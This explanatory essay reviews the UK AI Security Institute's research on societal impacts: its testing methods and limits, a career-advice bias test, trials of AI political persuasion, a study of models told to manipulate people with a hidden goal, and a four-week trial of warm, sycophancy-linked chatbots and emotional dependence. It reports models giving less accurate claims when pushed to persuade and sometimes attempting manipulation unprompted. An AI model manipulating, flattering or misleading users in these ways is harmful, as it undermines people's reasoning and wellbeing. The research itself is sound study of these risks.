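# The UK AI Security Institute's research on societal impacts and resilience

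## What the Institute tries to assess before release, and the limits it states

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced AI models and studies their effects on people and institutions. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year, and sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged that department with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026. The Institute's website still listed the old department as its home on 30 November, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate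 Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Institute is not a regulator and has no responsibility for release decisions, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Pre-deployment assessment, meaning tests on a model before its developer releases it for general use, therefore depends on companies' consent. The Institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), wrote in the progress report *AI Safety Institute* that nine leading AI companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. A year after the launch, the Institute's director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the organisation on a statutory footing. By November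 2026 the Institute still had no power to demand access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, described an arrangement that still depended on goodwill. They could point to Politico's report in September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that evaluations of the latest models were under way.

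In February 2024, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead the work on societal impacts. Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations. It defined societal impacts as the "direct impact of advanced AI systems on both individuals and society", including how far interacting with the systems affects people and which tasks people use them for, at work and in private. The founding paper had given a more specific list, which included psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions. It said part of this work was expected to take place after release, using usage data and incident reports.

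Beside the definition the Institute listed four methods:

- **Automated capability assessments**, in which researchers put sets of safety-relevant questions to several models and compare the answers.
- **Red-teaming**, in which subject experts spend time with a model, probe what it can do and try to break its safeguards.
- **Human uplift evaluations**, which measure how much a model would help a bad actor with a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as web search.
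- **AI agent evaluations**, which cover systems that plan, use tools such as a browser and act with little supervision.

These methods fit the definition poorly. Only the uplift evaluations measure people, and they concern what a malicious person could do with a model. Much of "societal impacts" covers how a model affects ordinary users who mean no harm. Assessing that requires a human-impact study, and the list has none. Later in the same document, the Institute did promise to develop user studies of psychological effects and of effects on what people believe.

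### Three levels of evidence

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023), published a month before the Institute opened, distinguishes three layers of assessment: capability, or what a model does; human interaction, or how it affects the person using it; and systemic impact, or how it affects a society in which millions of people use it.

In the case of misinformation, researchers can learn whether a model writes a convincing false news story by reading what it writes. Whether readers believe the story depends on who they are and where they come across it, so somebody has to study readers. Any resulting loss of trust in public media may appear only at scale. As *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the scheme, tests of the model alone give early indications of harm but are never sufficient evidence of it.

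At the middle level the standard instrument is the randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance. Suppose researchers want to know whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views of a policy. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would tell them little, because the two groups already differ in age, education, politics and much else. If a coin toss decides who talks to the chatbot, those differences even out on average, and any gap at the end comes either from the conversation or from the luck of the draw. That gap is the treatment effect:

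treatment effect = average outcome in the treated group − average outcome in the control group

Random error in a trial's result shrinks slowly as the number of participants grows. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial with 500 people in each group estimates the effect to within about 3 points either way (at the usual 95% confidence level). Halving that margin takes four times as many people.

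Ilott and Leung described the Institute's uplift studies as akin to such trials: representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI, and researchers measure whether it gives them a boost. The trouble is time. In October 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the staff described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing:

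| Tier | What it involves | What triggers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | Routine first pass | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out capabilities, some expert red-teaming | Signs of a relevant increase in capability | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full red-teaming, possibly a human uplift study | A significant jump, or concerning results at the standard tier | Several weeks |

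The Institute runs a study with human participants last, and only if a cheaper test has already given cause for concern. That seems reasonable for cyber-attack skills, but it is harder to defend for effects on beliefs or emotions, where it is far from clear which automated score should prompt a human study. One open question the Institute listed is how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher one. To save time, it writes, reviews and approves its experiments before a model arrives. It was also considering doing most of the testing on earlier "proxy" models, though it did not yet know how to define when a proxy is similar enough to the model the company will release.

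### The career-advice test

One of the Institute's earliest societal-impacts tests, which it showed at the Bletchley summit and summarised in February 2024, belongs entirely to the first level. Researchers generated profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personality traits, and varied either the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, a proxy for social class. They set the model up as the teenager's "friend", as some existing apps do, and had it recommend a main career path based on what it had learned during the relationship. They chose careers because biased advice could plausibly reduce the user's earnings, which can be measured.

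One profile described a teenager interested in French and History. When told that the teenager's parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When told that they were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74%.

The design works like a controlled experiment with the model as its subject. The teenager's interests stay fixed and only parental wealth changes, so the gap of 80 percentage points is the effect of wealth on this model's advice to this teenager. Because the test doesn't require recruiting teenagers, an evaluator can run it in the days before a release and a developer can act on the result.

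It is unclear how far the result generalises, because the Institute offered the figures as an example and its summary did not include the model's name, the number of runs, or the average gap across all the profiles. The Institute also said that the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to be robust evaluations research.

More is unknown at the other two levels. Teenagers may never mention their parents' jobs to such an app. They may ignore what it recommends, or they may already get the same advice from teachers and relatives, in which case the model adds little. The percentages also don't show which recommendation would have served this teenager better. A trial could answer some of this by randomly assigning teenagers to one version of the advice or the other and recording which courses they apply for. But an ethics board would have good reason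 to object to deliberately steering poorer children away from a profession, and effects on earnings take a decade or more to show. Whether such an app narrows the intake of the diplomatic service can't be measured until the app is popular. The Institute drew a similar lesson from its bias work and said it wanted to base later evaluations on realistic user behaviour and settings.

### What the Institute has said about its own science

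The Institute has been open about how little its tests can support, and over fifteen months its statements on the point became more sweeping.

In February 2024 the Institute called safety testing "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". Its evaluations were therefore not comprehensive assessments, and they were not meant to designate any system as "safe". There was no pass mark, so a company cannot say that its model passed. A worrying result can give a government or a developer early warning, but a result that shows no problems supports no conclusion about risks that nobody tested for.

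In the October 2024 statement, the Institute's staff judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations in general, not just the Institute's own, to act as certification. On their view, a private auditor could not give a company the assurance that the government declined to give. They still saw several uses for testing. Outsiders without a commercial stake can check companies' claims about their models, developers can fix a safeguard after being shown an attack that defeats it, and governments can repeat the same tests over time to see where capabilities are heading. But the staff warned against strong claims based on automated tests alone, and said they were a long way from being able to claim that they could draw out the most a determined user could get from a system. Ilott and Leung repeated a month later that the tests, by then run on 16 models, were not "government safety certificates".

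By May 2025 the criticism extended to the measurements themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* said that model evaluation suffered from "a lack of consensus around methods and language", immature tools and protocols, and haphazard data analysis, including the handling of uncertainty. I think this is the most damaging of the three statements because it applies to alarming results as much as to reassuring ones.

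Two institutes' scores for the same model may not be comparable if their methods differ, and an apparent rise from one model to the next may be noise if evaluators treat uncertainty casually. The safest comparisons are between results from one team that ran the same test in the same way and reported the margin of error. The career-advice figures would not meet that standard because they were published without the number of runs, although a gap of 80 points is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few runs.

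The same agenda contains the Institute's plans for improvement. Its Science of Evaluations team stress-tests the Institute's own claims and methods, and it planned an open-source package for estimating uncertainty when data are scarce. Scarcity is a growing problem because long, complex tasks are expensive to run, so each model gets few attempts. The team was exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which borrow information from related tasks and related AI models. In the simplest version, the estimate for a task is a weighted average:

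estimate = w × (score on this task) + (1 − w) × (average score on related tasks)

The weight w rises towards 1 as runs accumulate. If ten runs give a weight of one half, a model that passed nine of them, compared with 60% on related tasks, gets an estimate of 75%, with a range around it. This guards against reading too much into a lucky streak, but it doesn't show whether the task was the right one to measure. A narrower range around "93% diplomat" would add no information about the teenager's response.

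Countries have also begun to agree at the first level. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The UK is its coordinator in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, listed eight points on which members agreed. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they test, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider how models perform across languages and cultures.

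Five questions stayed open:

- whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- how much to disclose
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models

The last bears directly on societal impacts, because a teenager talks to an app that combines a model with a persona and a memory. By July, when members met in Seoul, the Singaporean institute had published an essay on systems, the Canadian institute one on disclosure, and the French institute one on priorities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

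The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), at the time of the Seoul meeting. It covers automated evaluations of models but excludes human uplift studies, the interpretation of results, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way. The career-advice test would be a propensity evaluation. The guidance also warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure. This is a serious concern for research on societal impacts, because persuasion and attachment happen in people. The members' next priority is AI agents.

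### The change of name and the two teams

Bias was only briefly on the Institute's agenda. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In the same announcement Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change".

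Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

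The claim of continuity holds for weapons and cyber-attacks, which were priorities from the start, but not for bias. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, and the Institute itself showcased the career-advice test. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, was "deeply concerned" at the decision to drop the focus on bias.

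The May 2025 agenda has six risk domains, and two of them continue the rest of the societal-impacts work, divided roughly as in the 2024 definition. Human Influence covers the effects of interacting with AI. Its researchers mainly run laboratory studies with human participants, including trials of political persuasion, and they look at three dangers: deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. Societal Resilience, a new activity that year, examines what people and organisations use AI for and tracks the risks that emerge as they adopt it.

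In 2023, researchers compared the career advice a model gave to richer and poorer teenagers. In its later Human Influence plans, the Institute aimed to find out whether people who consult a model about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off as a result.

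## Measuring whether conversations with AI change political beliefs

The Institute (AISI) built its persuasion research around trials with people, although testing only what a chatbot writes is much cheaper. Anna Gausen, a member of the Human Influence team, explained why in a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*.

Gausen ranked five methods by cost. The cheapest is a refusal benchmark, which checks whether a model declines requests to influence someone. Next are automated conversations between the model and a simulated user, red-teaming by experts, analysis of real chat logs after release, and randomised trials, which cost the most. Most evaluators use the two cheapest methods because they can repeat them for every new model. Both methods can identify arguments that look persuasive, but they mainly record the model's side of the exchange. An argument's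 effect depends on the reader and can build up over a long conversation or repeated ones. Gausen called randomised trials the gold standard for measuring effects on people.

### Three experiments with 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the team's largest trial. It appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments on UK adults from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The first compared models of different sizes, the second tested ways of training a model to persuade, and the third compared leading commercial models of the time. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, counting some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

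Each participant first rated three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, and the average was their attitude score. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to conditions. In the main treatment, they instructed a model to persuade the participant of a fixed position using one of eight strategies. The position was one of 707 that the researchers had balanced between left and right. After a conversation of two to ten turns, the participant rated the same statements again.

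A control group answered the same questions but had no persuasive conversation. People's answers can drift when they rate a statement twice, especially if they have to explain their view in between, as everyone did here. Subtracting the control group's average removes that drift.

In the paper's third experiment, participants whose model was told to provide facts and evidence ended with an average agreement of 74.50. The average was 71.68 when the model was told only to "be as persuasive as you can".

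effect of the facts instruction = 74.50 − 71.68 = 2.82 points

Hackenburg and colleagues' own estimate, which adjusts for people's starting opinions, is 2.81. This is how much the instruction added to the effect of a conversation that was already persuasive. To measure the effect of the whole conversation, they made the same subtraction against the control group. In the first experiment, talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 8.80 points. With a standard error of 0.39, the 95% confidence interval is 8.80 ± 1.96 × 0.39, or about 8.0 to 9.6. This average could come from many people moving a little or from a few moving a lot.

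Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it, and their views moved by 6.05 points. A month later, the message's effect was 3.00 points, about half of the original. The effect of the conversation had fallen to 3.17 points, or 36% of the original, and a second set of GPT-4o conversations kept 42% of its effect. Conversation was clearly more persuasive on the day, but the difference had almost disappeared after a month.

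### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers varied the models and their instructions separately, which let them put a figure on each factor.

| What changed | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times the training compute | +1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | With a reward model against without | +2.32 |
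| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | With a reward model against without | +0.63 |
| Prompt | Facts and evidence against the basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | With information about the user against without | +0.43 |

Training compute, used here to measure model size, is the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training. Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves. The reward model was a second AI model that the team had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's views. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Training models only to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

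The reward model raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.6 in the same experiment. Anyone can download this Llama model, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. Safeguards at the largest companies would therefore not stop a determined group from building its own persuasive chatbot.

Personalisation mattered least, although people have worried for years about political messages tailored to individual voters. The team tried putting the participant's views in the model's prompt and using personal data in each of the two kinds of persuasion training, but none of these three methods added as much as one point. Several strategies from psychology did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views, did 1.5 points worse. It may still work for human canvassers,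 since the experiment tested only how well a model carries it out.

The researchers attribute most of these differences to the amount of information. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that, across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The pattern has exceptions. In the third experiment, models that stressed what other people believe averaged 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 for models with the basic instruction, but persuaded slightly less. Participants were assigned to strategies at random, but a strategy changes more than the number of claims, so the result does not prove that adding one more claim will move opinion by 0.3 points.

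GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims, and a version with web search scored the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's (0.84). The whole sample came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, but the factors that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the models were told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 73% to 45% for xAI's Grok-3.

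The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy dropped a little further but it was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary for general readers, suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones.

### Predicting the effect of an unreleased model

Suppose a company is about to release a new model and the Institute knows how much compute went into it. The study offers a formula:

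predicted gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new model's compute ÷ old model's compute)

The formula predicts that ten times the compute would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive and a hundred times would add 3.2 points, on top of an effect of roughly 10.6 points for the leading models of early 2025. This would have failed on the study's own models. By outside estimates, Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so it should have been 1.7 points more persuasive, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same initial training differed by more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

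Among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 1.83 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the increase was 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are compatible with no relationship between size and persuasiveness. New commercial models also come with their developers' own post-training, and evaluators usually can't see how the company trained them.

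A computer can count a model's claims before release. A high count is a reason to run a trial but can't replace one, because models that make more claims don't always change opinions more. With instructions to use facts, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5.

Researchers running a trial of the finished model also have to decide which version of its behaviour to test. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation looked most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. A test with an ordinary prompt could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a campaign could make the same model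 with some effort.

### AI against expert persuaders

If information is what persuades people, AI should out-persuade even very good human persuaders, because it can write out facts faster than anyone can type them. The team tested this between October 2025 and May 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first reported the results in June 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed a UK policy by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

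| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Many then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Those who were coached improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

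The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports the explanation from the *Science* study, although the restriction changed speed, length and the number of facts at once.

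The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

These people were strangers typing to each other, a setting where how much someone can write matters a lot. A friend or a canvasser at the door has advantages that the experiment left out. In its December review of two years of research, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the Institute claimed an AI advantage over human experts only for short text conversations.

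### When voters ask the questions

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue for. Voters who choose to use a chatbot mostly want information, and the Institute's results on that kind of use are more reassuring. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) surveyed nearly 2,500 people about the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had consulted one for political information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. In randomised trials, the study then compared people who researched political issues with AI and people who searched the internet. Political knowledge changed by almost the same amount in both groups.

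This is compatible with a nine-point effect on attitudes. The trials differ in whether they measured knowledge or opinion, in what the model was trying to do, and most importantly in what they compared. The *Science* study compared having a persuasive conversation with not having one, whereas the election trials compared AI with another good source of information. If AI and search had each moved opinions by nine points, a comparison like the one in the election trials would have shown no difference.

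A chatbot can also inform and persuade at once. A model that gives ten true arguments for a policy and none against it leaves the reader better informed and probably more favourable. On a test of factual knowledge, that would count as a success. So the election result is evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbot use misinforms voters, but it gives little reassurance about a chatbot whose operator wants to persuade them.

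### From the trial to an election

Participants in the persuasion trials had signed up for paid surveys and were not a representative sample of the UK, but the main results barely changed when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the data by age, sex and education. Willingness to talk is a bigger problem because reweighting can't correct for it. Participants in the *Science* study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but their conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. That suggests real interest, though these people had already set aside time for a survey. AISI said it was unclear how far people would choose such conversations in ordinary life.

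A rough calculation shows how much depends on this:

average shift across the electorate = share of voters reached × effect per conversation

If 5% of voters had a conversation as effective as the one with GPT-4o, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44 points that day and by about 0.16 points a month later. Opposing campaigns could cancel out part of that shift. A chatbot that reached half the electorate every week would have a larger effect, but no trial has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

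Effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their contest with experts, five to ten months after most of the conversations. They reported in a revision of their paper that, among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that the AI changed people's views, because participants who had only been polite to the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up for months.

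Some commentators doubt that these findings matter outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the effects should be visible because every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to highly persuasive AI, but found no evidence of them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thought that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over to the real world. They may be right, but the absence of visible effects is weak evidence, because nobody could detect a half-point shift in an election result without a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, but it is not known how many people reply or for how long.

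### Attempts and success in three countries

Testing only politics in one country is also narrow. Google DeepMind ran a broader test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, and published the first results in the model's release documents, which shows that a developer can fit human trials into a release schedule. The full account, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covers 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting fear, unlike persuasion with sound evidence.

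One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The study therefore compared the AI with another form of persuasion, so its results aren't directly comparable with the *Science* figures.

The researchers measured separately how often the model attempted manipulation and how often participants changed their minds or acted. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants' beliefs, or on their willingness to sign a petition or give money. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, though they may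 not have caused this. The finding supports Gausen's case for trials, because judged by an automated count of tactics alone, one version would have seemed more than three times as manipulative as the other. The count is still useful because it showed that the model sometimes tried to manipulate people without being told to, which the Institute's persuasion trials were not designed to detect.

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Akbulut and colleagues suggested that safety training may have made the model cautious about health, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic. They also suggested that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing.

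Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A trial that recorded only attitudes, as the *Science* study did with its British participants, would have missed the difference in commitment to action.

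## Measuring emotional dependence and covert influence

Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for emotional needs that makes losing the system distressing or leaves the user open to harm. It takes longer to form than a change of opinion, which researchers can detect in a persuasion trial minutes after one conversation. AISI made emotional dependence one of four priorities for the outside research it funds.

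*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explained why ordinary safety tests miss harms of this kind. Most tests send a model one message and grade the reply. Suppose a student talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply might pass a safety test, but warmth that is harmless in one exchange could, over many, lead the student to depend on the companion for comfort and for decisions. Some behaviours, such as expressing human-like desires, may also appear only after a few turns.

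Ibrahim and colleagues also criticized standard tests for treating all users as the same person and for mainly recording the model's side of an exchange. Gausen later made the second criticism too. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange over many turns or sessions and measures changes in the user. Researchers can do this with live participants or with chat logs from a released product. They can also simulate users if they check the results against real people.

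### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such an evaluation with live participants. Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

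The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

To control the warmth, the team used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. From thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant, the researchers trained a further list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one middle layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

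steered activations = original activations + λ × v

The five versions had λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can get a model to stop following it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

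Steering changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the effect attributed to warmth may be due to sycophancy.

### Less enjoyment, more attachment

The main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones. All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

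| Measure | Warm minus cold, average (points) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The warm models' lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Steady after the first week |

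The first row shows that a single session would have overstated people's lasting preference for warm models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session, from 11 points in the first session to about 4 after 19 more. Developers often train models on the preferences people express in a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing.

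Kirk and colleagues interpreted the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Participants with warm models enjoyed them less over time, grew sadder about the conversations ending, and expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship than those with cold models.

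Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that excitement also fades and attachment also grows in a good marriage. But a marriage usually brings some benefit. In the trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the warm models made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The researchers saw an early sign of dependence because people wanted more of the interactions even though they enjoyed them less and gained no measurable benefit.

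They also looked for the pattern in individuals. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose. To compare the versions, they calculated a "number needed to harm", a figure that epidemiologists use:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with warm models − share affected with cold models)

Warm models added about 4 percentage points to the share of people who showed the pattern, or one extra person in every 23. Discussing personal matters with a warm model added about 9 points, or one in every 11, compared with discussing policy with a cold model.

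These figures warrant caution. The classification depended only on whether each person's two trend lines sloped up or down, so a slight drift counted as much as a steep one. Sadness rose even among people who used the coldest model, mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Some of this sadness could be regret that a pleasant, paid routine was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. The extra rise among people who used warm models was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

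The comparison of topics is relevant to the Institute's question of whether personal advice from a model leaves people better off. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, based on questions about using the model's advice and wanting to talk to it between sessions. After a month, their emotional health was slightly worse than the policy group's (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than that of people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspected that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. Their model was a general-purpose chatbot, and one designed for therapy might do better.

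### Saying goodbye

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye.

Plenty of people are polite to machines, so that number means little by itself. The separate study provides a comparison, since its 1,506 participants had the same choice after one session. Kirk and colleagues reported the difference as an odds ratio of 2.02. Odds are the share who did something divided by the share who did not:

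odds after four weeks = 0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.79

odds after one session = 0.79 ÷ 2.02 = 0.39, which corresponds to about 28%

The rate of saying goodbye rose from roughly 28% to 44%, an increase of a little over half. The paper describes the daily users as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, which is true of the odds but not the probability.

Even that comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Within the four-week study, participants did not say goodbye to warm models significantly more often than to cold ones on average. Moderately warm models had the highest rate of goodbyes, but the coldest model also had a high rate. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. These results support the claim that daily contact builds some kind of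 bond more strongly than the claim that friendliness builds it.

### Whether this amounts to dependence

Some psychologists think the terms "attachment" and "addiction" overstate people's involvement with AI. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, described a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead saw a wide spectrum of involvement.

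The four-week trial is compatible with that view. Kirk and colleagues wrote that severe dependence involves carrying on despite harm, which they did not find in their sample of the general population. They compared their result to milder cases, in which a habit crowds out healthier activities. The trial also did not test for compulsion, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it.

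In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. After four weeks, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people turned to it more often.

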